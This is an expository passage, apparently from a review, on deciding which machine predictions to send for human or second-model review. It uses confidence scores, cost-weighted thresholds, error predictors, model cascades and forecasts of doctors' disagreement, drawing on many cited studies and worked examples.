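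As group B in the 1,000-case pile showed, ranking machine errors well is not enough if the reviewer finds the same cases hard. Lemma 4.1 of *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* gives a condition under which human error can be left out. The lemma assumes that confidence ranks the machine's errors perfectly. Then, if ranking cases by machine error gives the same order as ranking them by machine error minus human error, both rules have the same deferral curve. The simplest way to meet this condition is for human error to be the same on every case.

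Human error can also vary, as long as it rises more slowly than machine error. Compare two hypothetical reviewers:

| Machine error | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1's error | 7% | 17% | 27% |
| Errors saved per 100 reviews | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| Reviewer 2's error | 12% | 36% | 60% |
| Errors saved per 100 reviews | −2 | −6 | −10 |

Both reviewers make more errors on cases where the machine is more uncertain. The uncertainty rule still puts the most useful reviews first with reviewer 1, whose error rises more slowly than the machine's. Reviewer 2's error rises faster than the machine's, so the rule starts with the reviews that do the most harm. The condition that the machine's error rises faster than the reviewer's can also fail with a specialist who is excellent on some kinds of case and poor on others.

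Li and colleagues' results resemble those of reviewer 1. They compared JEV with the stronger GPT-6 Astra on 4,850 judgments. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong 5.3% of the time and GPT-6 5.6%. When JEV's confidence was lower, JEV was wrong 32.3% of the time and GPT-6 25.0%. GPT-6's error rate also rose on these cases, but less than JEV's. Passing the low-confidence cases to GPT-6 therefore reduced errors, but passing it the rest as well would not have reduced them further.

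A reviewer that is weaker overall can still help if it does better on the cases the stronger model finds hard. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 9,852 items to see how well they spot false, unsupported or contradictory text and failures to follow instructions. For each kind of error, the most accurate model passed its least confident items to the second best, which could pass some on to the third. This improved on the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points for three of the five kinds of error. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose how many items to pass on using the same items they tested on.

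### Ambiguity that nobody can resolve

A score near 0.5 can mean that the model has learned too little about a kind of case, or that the case doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Researchers call the first *epistemic* uncertainty and the second *aleatoric* uncertainty. Ranking cases by uncertainty puts both kinds at the top of the review list. A doctor may quickly diagnose a rare disease that was missing from the training data, but may have to guess as well if the photograph is too blurred to show the disease.

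An ensemble can partly separate the two. If several models give different values of m for the same case, and m̄ is their average, then

m̄(1−m̄) = (average of m(1−m)) + (variance of m across the models).

Suppose that two models both give a photograph a probability of 0.5, so both treat it as ambiguous. The total is 0.25, and all of it comes from the first term because the predictions are the same. If one model gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the total is again 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from their disagreement. More training data might settle that disagreement, and a doctor may be able to settle it now.

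The split is based on what the models have learned and leaves out what a reviewer knows. Every model may give a probability of 0.5 because none of them has the patient's medical history, which the doctor can look up. The models may also all give the same wrong answer, in which case their disagreement is zero.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* makes a related distinction between missing data and missing context, and tests it on film ratings. Its basic confidence score counted the past ratings behind each prediction. When the test users were new, dropping more of the predictions with the least data, up to 25%, steadily cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training data, dropping 10% cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. Having many old ratings helps little if tastes have since changed.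 Disagreement among five models worked better, cutting the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small reversal. No people reviewed the dropped predictions, so the test measures only how well each score found the machine's errors.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose that missing a diseased eye costs four times as much as a false alarm, and let a false alarm cost 1. If m is the probability of disease, labelling the eye healthy has an expected cost of 4m, and labelling it diseased has an expected cost of 1−m. These are equal when m is 0.2, so the machine should label every eye above 0.2 as diseased. The expected cost of the better label is the smaller of 4m and 1−m:

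| m | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label | healthy | healthy | either | diseased | diseased | diseased |
| Expected cost | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| m(1−m) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

A flawless doctor would save the whole expected cost, so the photograph at 0.20 is the best one to review first. Ranking by m(1−m) puts the photograph at 0.50 first, where a review saves less. It also ranks the photographs at 0.20 and 0.80 equally, although reviewing the one at 0.20 saves four times as much.

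A clinic can make this mistake by lowering its threshold without changing its triage score. At m = 0.30, the machine labels the eye diseased, although the probability that it is healthy is 0.70. The triage score uses the higher probability, so the case looks fairly certain even though the label is wrong 70% of the time.

Ranking by distance from the new threshold is only a partial fix, because the photographs at 0.10 and 0.30 are equally far from 0.20 but have expected costs of 0.40 and 0.70. The clinic should instead rank by the smaller of 4m and 1−m, which needs no new data. However, this ranking assumes that m is a calibrated probability. If only 10% of eyes with a score of 0.20 are diseased, the expected cost peaks at a higher score, which the clinic has to find.

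### Confident errors

A score can rank most mistakes well and still leave some at the bottom of the list. Li and colleagues counted how many of each model's mistakes had a confidence of at least 0.9 when it chose the better of two answers:

| Model | Easier test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

A rule that sent only answers below 0.9 for review would miss all of these mistakes. Some kinds of case produce more of them. The ranking quality of JEV's confidence was 0.76 when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 0.84 when both answers had the same style. JEV also checked 200 general answers for false statements without a source to check against. Its verdicts matched the human labels only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91. The ranking quality of its confidence was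 0.498, no better than guessing, so no cut-off would have helped.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why image classifiers make such errors and tests a partial remedy. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, called *features*, and calculates the label probabilities from them. ViT-B/16, a common classifier, has 768 features. For any given image, the classifier's confidence (its highest label probability) responds to small changes in only one direction through this 768-dimensional space. In the other 767 directions, the image's features can move away from those of the training images while the confidence stays almost the same. Two images can therefore have a confidence of 0.98 for the same label even if only one looks like a typical example.

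Their method, called CANARY, adds a measure of how typical an image is. It starts with training images that the classifier labelled correctly and removes the 512 directions in which their features vary most, since confidence already captures most of that information. In what remains, it measures the distance from a new image to the training images with the predicted label, using the hundredth nearest. It then converts this distance and the classifier's confidence to percentiles and combines them:

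w ln(confidence percentile) + (1−w) ln(typicality percentile).

The images with the lowest scores are the most suspect. The weight on confidence, w, was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the five main classifiers, so confidence still counted for most of the score.

Shin and Kim tested those classifiers on 77 difficult image sets each, including blurred photographs and artistic drawings. On their main measure of ranking, CANARY matched or beat the highest probability in 382 of the 385 combinations, but the improvements were small. Average ranking quality rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, where confidence had been a weaker guide. Of every 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, CANARY put about 8 more in the right order for ViT-B/16 and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. These figures cover all mistakes, not just the confident ones. For ViT-B/16,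 the 18 other methods they tried all had lower average ranking quality than plain confidence.

CANARY can't detect an image that is typical of the wrong label. Group C in the 1,000-case pile could contain such images, with high confidence and high typicality. A clinic would find these mistakes only in another way, such as by checking a random sample of the answers it would normally accept without review.

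### Passing uncertain answers to another model

Several studies from 2026 test the whole process, with a second AI model in place of the human reviewer. In Li and colleagues' main test, JEV judged 1,610 pairs of answers and passed a pair to GPT-6 Astra when its confidence was below 0.9, a cut-off the researchers had chosen using 96 other pairs. JEV sent GPT-6 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's mistakes. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for everything.

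The benefit depended on how hard the pairs were. On the 1,340 easier pairs, JEV passed 25% to GPT-6, and the combination beat GPT-6 alone by 1.3 percentage points. On the 270 harder ones, JEV passed on 65%, and the combination was 0.7 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers then ran a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, where JEV alone was right only 76.1% of the time. With stricter cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.99, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it passed on 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. A clinic with a fixed review budget couldn't send more cases for review when they got harder.

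Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, shows that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best one to use with an uncertainty rule. Nine small models chose commands in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A program with fixed rules supplied the reference labels for 600 questions. Bailo replaced each model's least confident 30% of answers with those of a larger model that reasons before answering, and compared the result with replacing a random 30%:

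| Model | Accuracy alone | Ranking quality | Accuracy after replacement | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (base version) | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya (typed-decisions version) | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The four models were about equally accurate, but confidence was useful only for the two Laya models. Across all nine models, each tested with two orderings of the answer options, the rank correlation between ranking quality and gain was 0.87. The 15-point gain is somewhat overstated, because Bailo chose that model using the same questions. Using separate games to choose the model and the share of answers to replace gave a gain of 13 points, or 8 when the options were in random order.

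The confidence of Laya's base version mostly reflected the type of situation. It was high in fights, where the model was right 98% of the time, and low at exits, where it was never right. Within each type, its ranking quality was 0.52, almost the same as guessing. Choosing cases by confidence still helped because the larger model did better in the situations that Laya got wrong. When the larger model answered without reasoning, it tended to collect items at the wrong time, as Laya did, and the gain fell from 15 points to 7. The gain would also shrink if human reviewers had trouble with the same types of case as the model.

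Rahgozar and Mortezaagha tested a less precise signal. They had OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini screen papers for eight reviews of drug research and looked for answers that stated low or medium confidence or used words such as "might" or "unclear". On average, 22.2% of papers received such an answer, ranging from 6.5% to 32.7% across the reviews. The model then screened those papers again with extra information from the separate classifier described above, but none of its decisions changed.

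They conclude that language models like this one can't sort out their own uncertain cases. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because no people took part, and a model that sticks to its first answer may still have flagged the right papers for a person to check. They found that the separate classifier wasn't undecided more often in the reviews with more hedging, so the two signals may be measuring different kinds of difficulty. With only eight reviews, this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which signal is better at finding mistakes.

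### What an uncertainty rule can do without

The main advantage of an uncertainty rule is that a clinic can use it as soon as it has a model, without labelled cases or a record of reviewers' decisions.

The clinic needs labelled cases if it wants a fixed cut-off that guarantees a certain accuracy. Li and colleagues ran simulations in which they chose the most lenient cut-off that seemed to keep JEV's combination with GPT-6 within two percentage points of GPT-6 alone. The real loss exceeded two points in 40–50% of the simulations, however many labelled pairs they used. Allowing for sampling error when choosing the cut-off reduced this share to about 5% with roughly 100 labelled pairs. A clinic could use a similar set of labelled cases to check whether accuracy rises with confidence.

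Because the rule doesn't use reviewers' records, it needs no retraining when a new doctor joins, but it can't send that doctor the cases they are unusually good at.

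## Can a second model predict the first model's mistakes?

An uncertainty rule leaves confident errors unreviewed. To find them, a machine-error rule uses a second model, or *predictor*, trained on a record of the first model's right and wrong answers. In the 1,000-case pile, a perfect predictor would cut the errors left after 200 reviews from 127 to 94. Real predictors have rarely beaten the first model's confidence on images, but they have done better with language models whose confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right.

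### Learning from a record of mistakes

Building a predictor takes four steps:

1. Run the model on cases that already have reference labels.
2. Mark each answer 1 if it matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train the predictor to estimate, from information about a case, the probability that the mark is 1.
4. Apply the predictor to new cases and review those with the lowest probability first.

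In step 3, training adjusts the predictor h to make this total as small as possible:

sum of ℓ(h(f(x)), z) over the labelled cases,

where f(x) is the information about case x, z is the mark, and ℓ is a penalty for bad forecasts. A common penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If the predictor gives an answer a 90% chance of being right, the penalty is 0.1 when the answer is right and 2.3 when it is wrong.

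The small network that Raghu and colleagues trained on eye photographs is a predictor of this type. Other predictors learn from more detailed marks. ConfidNet, one of the methods that Pugnana and colleagues compared, estimates the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. If a classifier labels a diseased eye healthy with a confidence of 0.95, that probability is 0.05, while for a narrow mistake it might be 0.45. A simple right-or-wrong mark would be 0 for both mistakes.

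The second model should learn from the first model's results on cases that the first model didn't train on. Suppose a classifier trains on 10,000 photographs and gets 99.5% of them right, partly by memorising them, but gets only 90% of new photographs right. Checking its answers on the training photographs would give the second model 50 mistakes to learn from, and many of those might be on photographs with faulty labels. Checking its answers on 10,000 new photographs would give the second model 1,000 mistakes of the kind the classifier will make in the clinic.

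A clinic that buys its classifier can train the second model on all its labelled photographs, provided the seller didn't train the classifier on them. A clinic that trains its own classifier has to either hold some photographs back, which weakens the classifier, or use cross-fitting. This means dividing the photographs into, say, five parts, training five classifiers on four parts each, and marking each classifier's answers on the part it didn't train on. Every photograph gets a usable mark, but the marks describe five slightly different classifiers rather than the one the clinic will use.

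### What information to give the predictor

| Input | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Needs few labelled cases | Can't separate two cases with the same probabilities |
| Internal embedding | Contains features that the model extracted from the case | Leaves out features that the model discarded |
| Raw case | May contain clues that the model ignored | Needs many labelled cases |
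| Full written answer | Shows the reasoning and wording, and lets the predictor check the answer | Exists only for models that write |

An *embedding* is a model's list of features for a case.

A second model that sees only the first model's output probabilities may rank cases in the same order as the first model's confidence. This happens if it learns that accuracy rises steadily with confidence. The order changes only where the second model finds an exception. For example, predictions of "healthy" at 0.9 confidence might be wrong more often than predictions of "diseased" at 0.9.

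The embedding and the raw case can help the predictor distinguish between photographs that the classifier labels with the same confidence. The raw case can also include facts the classifier didn't receive, such as which camera took the photograph. If one camera produces a glare that the classifier mistakes for disease, the predictor can learn that a "diseased" label is less reliable on photographs from that camera.

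### When a record reveals more than confidence

A predictor can find blind spots like group C in the 1,000-case pile, where the machine is overconfident. A record of 1,000 labelled cases from the same source would contain about 100 cases from group C, including about 40 mistakes. If those cases share a recognisable feature, the predictor has enough examples to learn that the machine often makes mistakes on cases with that feature.

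If group C were a tenth as common, the same record would contain about ten such cases and four mistakes. The number of mistakes would vary by chance, falling between two and six in nine out of ten such records, so the estimated accuracy on the group could easily be 40% or 80%. The predictor would also have to pick out the right feature from many others that happened to coincide with a few mistakes.

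Confident errors are often scarce. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, averaged the outputs of 255 classifiers on each of several datasets. On most of the datasets, the average probability given to the correct label was below 0.2 in only a few cases. The shortage is worse with a better classifier, because one that is 99% accurate makes only about ten mistakes in 1,000 labelled cases.

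The choice of training measure may help a little. Across twenty prediction problems, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that a predictor doesn't always do best when it trains on the measure it will later forecast. For classifiers, training on the logarithm of the correct label's probability helped even when the goal was to forecast a different measure. The logarithm falls steeply as that probability approaches zero, so it gives a few confident errors a large influence on training.

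The record also goes out of date when the clinic buys a new camera or updates its classifier, because the old marks then describe cases or answers that no longer occur. Some mistakes never enter the record. If the doctors who set the reference labels miss the same sign of disease as the classifier, the clinic marks the classifier's wrong answers as right, and the predictor learns to predict that such answers are correct.

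### Why confidence was hard to beat on images

Researchers had been using different tasks and measures to test methods of predicting a classifier's mistakes, so two groups published large comparisons in 2022. Both used the classifier's highest probability as the baseline. This baseline is often called "softmax", after the function that turns raw scores into probabilities.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the error rate among the answers that the machine keeps, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Lower is better:

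| Test images | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 6.2% | 14.3% |
| Camelyon (medical tissue) | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Camelyon, with images unlike the training set | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 0.56% | 0.53% |

ConfidNet halved the errors on familiar tissue images, but most of that advantage disappeared when the images changed. It more than doubled the errors on the wildlife photographs. No other method consistently beat the softmax baselines either, except on kinds of images that were missing from the training data.

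Jaeger and colleagues also showed why comparing methods only by how well they rank answers can mislead. On both CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than another method, which averages the outputs of many copies of the classifier, each with random parts switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so the other method left fewer errors among the answers kept.

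Rounding can make a model's confidence look less useful than it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so probabilities very close to 1 are rounded to exactly 1, and those cases can no longer be ranked against each other. In one classifier, this rounding affected 82% of the CIFAR-10 images at the standard 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the ranking quality of its confidence from 0.86 to 0.95. A second model compared with the rounded confidence could therefore seem useful merely because it broke the ties.

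The other comparison used only medical images. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six datasets, including 42,670 photographs of the back of the eye. They used the same classifier for different scores wherever possible, so that differences between classifiers wouldn't affect the comparison. None of the scores, including ConfidNet and TrustScore, consistently beat softmax. TrustScore checks whether a case's embedding lies closer to training cases with the predicted label than to those with any other label. It did well on some datasets and badly on two where the embeddings of different labels overlapped more.

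Softmax's ranking quality in this test was above 0.75 on every dataset, but Bernhardt and colleagues report that it still misses a large share of the mistakes on most datasets, even when the clinic accepts false alarms on 20% of the correct answers.

In 2024, Pugnana and colleagues extended the comparison to 44 datasets, including both tables and images. Softmax and an ensemble version of it had the lowest average error, though most differences among the better methods were too small to be statistically reliable. Two of the worst methods, REG and SELE, follow the advice about unseen cases by training the classifier on half of the data and an error predictor on the other half.

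Their results show that holding back training data can reduce accuracy. On tasks with more than two labels, the researchers divided each method's error rate by that of always guessing the most common label. With 99% of the answers kept, the ratio was 0.20 for softmax and 0.26 for REG, mostly because REG's classifier had less training data. With only 70% kept, softmax improved to 0.13, while REG stayed at 0.26. REG's predictor had therefore removed almost a third of the cases without improving accuracy on the rest, relative to guessing. REG did well only in an extreme test with images of random dots. On a set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of the random images as genuine, while REG and one type of ensemble rejected them all.

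Similarly, Shin and Kim (2026) found that 18 other methods performed worse than plain confidence on their main classifier. A likely reason is that a predictor working from the embedding has little new information. The classifier has already used the same features, and usually many more labels, to estimate which answer is most probable. The predictor can do better only where the classifier used the features badly and the record contains enough mistakes to show it.

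### Predictors that read the answer

A predictor of a language model's mistakes can read the whole answer and check it against what it has learned elsewhere. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) built such predictors for eight language models of different sizes. Each model answered questions in its own words from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and another model marked the responses against the correct answers. This produced about 10,000 marked answers per model for training and about 3,500 for testing.

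The predictor was a small language model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers asked it whether an answer was right and used the probability of the token "yes" as the score. The same score from a model that has not been trained on answers marked right or wrong is known as P(True).

For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) had a ranking quality of 0.807. A predictor trained on Llama's record reached 0.857, and a general predictor trained on the records of all eight models reached 0.890. The general predictor learned from eight times as many marked answers, which may explain part of its lead. It also did better than single-model predictors on a different task, in which the models translated questions into database commands.

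The size of the improvement depended on how good the target model's own P(True) was:

| Target model | Ranking quality of its own P(True) | Ranking quality of the general predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 |

The last two models weren't among the eight in the training data, so what the predictor had learned applied beyond the models it was trained on. When at most 5% of unreviewed answers could be wrong, the general predictor allowed 30 percentage points more of Llama 3 70B's answers to go unreviewed than the model's own confidence did, and 10.8 points more than a predictor trained only on Llama's record. There was little room for improvement with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. None of the models was a frontier system from 2026, so it is unclear how much such a predictor would improve on using a current model's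 confidence alone.

Xiao and colleagues also varied what the predictor could read. Adding the chosen option to the question raised the general predictor's accuracy by seven percentage points, and adding the full text of the answer raised it further. Wording such as "I believe the answer is 4" carries information that a bare "4" does not. When the predictor had the question and the chosen option but not the full text, removing the name of the model that answered lowered its ranking quality only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor therefore relied mostly on whether the answer was plausible, and little on how a particular model tends to answer.

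The researchers then applied a predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its ranking quality was about the same as a TriviaQA-trained predictor's (0.896 compared with 0.895), but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an expected calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Xiao and colleagues describe this as weaker transfer across datasets than across models. The inaccurate probabilities would hardly matter for a machine-error rule but could lead to poor choices under a difference rule. Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

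### Is a model the best judge of its own answers?

A model might have internal signs of uncertainty that other models cannot access. If so, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to forecast, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's forecasts were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

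Predicting "right" every time would have done just as well as these percentages, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. Ranking quality is more informative, and it was also nearly equal, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen. When the predictors could also read Llama's answers, Qwen did much better than Llama, at 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen is better at the exam, so it can recognise a wrong answer more often.

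Some of the other results favour self-prediction. Given only the question, Qwen predicted its own success better than Llama predicted Qwen's (0.763 against 0.732). Gemma 3 27B predicted its own results correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for each of two larger models. But when four models predicted Llama 3.1 8B's results, Llama itself did worst. In another test, which involved no training, Qwen3-8B was better than the other four models at ranking all five models' answers, including the answers those four had written themselves. Any private information that models have about their own mistakes had less effect in these tests than general ability.

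Research on other kinds of self-knowledge has reached more positive conclusions. Binder, Chua and colleagues argue in *Looking Inward* (2025) that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Xiao and colleagues mention a wider debate over whether models have special access to facts such as their own preferences or changes researchers make to their internal activity. The two sets of findings are compatible. A model could be the best predictor of its own answers and still be no better than an outsider at predicting whether they are true, because that also depends on facts outside the model.

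### Forecasting failure before the model runs

An *assessor* predicts from the case alone whether a model will succeed, before the model produces an answer. This can save the cost of running a large model on cases that will go to a person anyway. A misleading answer can't influence the forecast, but the assessor also has no answer to check.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, tested simple assessors on 41 language models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They converted each question into numbers in four different ways and trained three kinds of classifier on each version, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. Most assessors ranked failures only slightly better or worse than guessing, and the best had a ranking quality near 0.7.

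The results looked acceptable only when up to 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong. The most accurate model got about 75% of the questions right, so an assessor had to reject few wrong answers to meet that limit. When the researchers lowered the limit to 10% or 5%, the share of questions that the best model-assessor pairs could accept fell sharply. It fell again on a different set of reasoning problems, where different pairs did best.

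These assessors used only a numerical summary of the question's text, so *PredictaBoard* gives a starting point that stronger assessors could improve on. Xiao and colleagues trained full language models as predictors on questions alone, and most had a ranking quality between 0.70 and 0.76. Predictors that could also read the answers usually did better, with about 0.78 to 0.89 on the same exam.

Like other predictors, an assessor needs a new record of results for each new model. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reduced the testing needed by using the records of older models. They tested a new model on a small set of reference questions and gave the results to an assessor trained on the older records to predict success on other questions. On familiar kinds of question, this assessor did about as well as one trained on the new model's full record.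 Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as more elaborate selection. On unfamiliar kinds of question, all the assessors did considerably worse.

### When both machines make the same mistake

A predictor that judges whether an answer is plausible will approve a wrong answer if it shares the first model's misconception. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often this happens among models that grade text. It compared JEV, the commercial judging model described earlier, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All four answered the same 5,003 questions as human judges, such as whether an essay or a chatbot's reply met a particular standard.

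The three language models judged the 84 items on which JEV made its most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of graded items. They gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same standard and the same human verdict. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors of a second judging model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies did only slightly better, repeating 94.8% of JEV's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

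At a repeat rate of 96%, a second model would disagree with the first on fewer than two of the 40 confident errors in group C. At 50%, it would disagree on 20. A clinic that sent doctors only the cases on which the two models disagreed could therefore miss nearly all of the mistakes it most wanted to find.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models agreed on but most raters rejected. On items with several human raters, JEV made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on items where the raters disagreed. Such readings can't explain all of the overlap, since the models also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

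The overlap limits how much a second model can help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which JEV passed its least confident items to one of the three inexpensive language models. Even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points on any set of items.

None of the judges in this study had trained on a record of JEV's mistakes. A predictor that learns from such a record has a better chance of finding errors the models share, because people supplied the labels used to mark JEV's answers right or wrong. If every model mistakes the same harmless feature for disease, comparing their answers won't reveal the error, but the record will contain repeated wrong answers on photographs with that feature. The predictor still needs enough of those photographs and an input that shows the feature.

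## Can human mistakes be predicted?

A difference rule needs a forecast of the reviewers' mistakes as well as the machine's. In principle, a clinic can forecast doctors' mistakes the same way it forecasts the machine's, by labeling past answers right or wrong and training a predictor on the labels. But these labels are expensive, so researchers often train on a substitute for them. Doctors may also become more or less accurate than their past record once a triage rule starts choosing their cases.

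### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

Researchers need a reference label to judge whether a doctor graded an eye photograph correctly, and that label is a verdict agreed by three doctors. To estimate how likely a doctor is to misgrade the photograph, they also need grades from several more doctors. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) had both only for a small test set, in which photographs typically had more than ten separate grades and an agreed verdict. Photographs in the main collection typically had one to three grades and no agreed verdict.

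If several people have read every case, the majority vote of the others is an easier reference label to obtain for judging each person's answers. Shah and colleagues compared each of five radiologists with the majority of the other four, so no radiologist's answer counted toward the label used to judge it. With only two doctors per case there is no majority, and the clinic can tell only whether they agree.

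Raghu and colleagues measured disagreement as the chance that two random draws from a photograph's grades differ:

U = 1 − (sum of p² over the possible grades),

where p is the share of doctors who gave that grade. Suppose that five doctors choose between two labels:

| Doctors who are wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
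| Disagreement (U) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0 |

Disagreement among doctors rises with their error rate until most of them are wrong, then falls as the error rate keeps rising. If all five doctors overlook the same faint sign of disease, their disagreement (U) is 0 and human error is 100%. A difference rule that used U would treat this photograph as one that doctors read perfectly.

Disagreement among doctors can indicate where they make more mistakes, as two of the eye photographs show. The agreed grade for both was 1, meaning no disease. Every doctor gave the first photograph a 1, but their grades for the second varied widely, so they made more mistakes on the photograph they disagreed about. However, disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the doctors share. Raghu and colleagues note that individual doctors tend to give lower grades than a panel that discusses the case,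 so doctors may unanimously grade some diseased eyes as healthy.

Disagreement can also overstate error. If half the doctors grade an eye 4 and the other half grade it 5, U is 0.5, even though every doctor has correctly referred the patient.

Some mistakes have little to do with the case. Raghu and colleagues cite research on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with each other 25% of the time and with themselves 20%. When doctors contradict their own readings that often, a predictor can at best estimate how often they will be wrong, not which readings they will get wrong.

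### Predicting disagreement directly

The indirect way to forecast disagreement is to train a classifier to predict how doctors' grades will be spread, and then calculate U from its output. The direct way, which Raghu and colleagues call *direct uncertainty prediction*, is to calculate U from the doctors' actual grades and train a model to predict it.

The order matters when doctors have information that the model isn't given. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor gives the first patient a 1 and the second a 3. The doctors agree about each patient, so U is 0 for both. A classifier that receives only the photograph learns that half of the grades are 1 and half are 3, which gives a U of 0.5. A model trained directly on U learns the correct value, 0.

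Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this example. Let o be everything the doctors know about a patient and x the part that the model receives. With ideal training, the two forecasts are

direct = average of U over all patients with the same x,

indirect = U of the average spread of grades for those patients.

The direct forecast is correct on average. The indirect one is too high because U is *concave* (its graph curves downwards). By Jensen's inequality, a concave function's value at an average is at least as large as the average of its values. The two forecasts are equal only if the doctors' extra information makes no difference to their grades. For this U, the excess is the variance of each grade's probability among patients with the same x, added up over the grades. In the example, the probability of a 1 is 100% for one patient and 0% for the other, so its variance is 0.25. Grade 3 contributes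 another 0.25, giving the excess of 0.5.

An excess that was the same on every case would leave the ranking unchanged, but Raghu and colleagues' second example shows how an excess that varies between cases can ruin it. Points on a line come equally often from two bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors know a point's position o and label it "left" or "right" according to the odds that it came from each curve. The model receives only |o|, the point's distance from zero.

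| Distance from zero | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True disagreement | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Direct forecast | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Indirect forecast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A distance of 2 could mean a position of −2, which doctors nearly always label "left", or 2, which they nearly always label "right". The classifier can't distinguish the two positions, so it gives even odds at every distance and its score can't rank the points. The direct forecast is exact because doctors disagree equally often at −2 and 2.

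When the researchers trained models on more complicated versions of this problem, the direct method's ranking quality was 0.055 to 0.092 higher. The direct method also did better on blurred pictures of house numbers (0.880 compared with 0.758), even though that test hid no information from the model. Theorem 1 therefore can't fully explain its advantage.

### A small gain on real photographs

The advantage was smaller on eye photographs. These are the ranking qualities of the best model of each kind:

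| What the score had to predict | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors disagree with each other | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Doctors' grades are far apart | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| Majority grade differs from the agreed verdict | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| Same, where the majority found no disease | 0.813 | 0.846 |
| Doctors' referral decision differs from the verdict | 0.855 | 0.862 |

The last three rows are the better test for triage because they use the agreed verdict instead of disagreement. They show that models trained only on disagreement can find many photographs that doctors get wrong, including some where most doctors missed the disease.

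The direct models scored higher in every comparison, but their lead of 0.015 in the first row means they put only 15 more of every 1,000 pairs in the right order. For referral, the decision that matters most to patients, they put only 7 more in the right order. Retraining the classifier's last stage on photographs with several grades, and calibrating the classifier, raised its score in the first row from 0.734 to 0.766, a larger gain than switching methods gave. The same changes did not improve its score in the second row, where the direct method had its largest lead.

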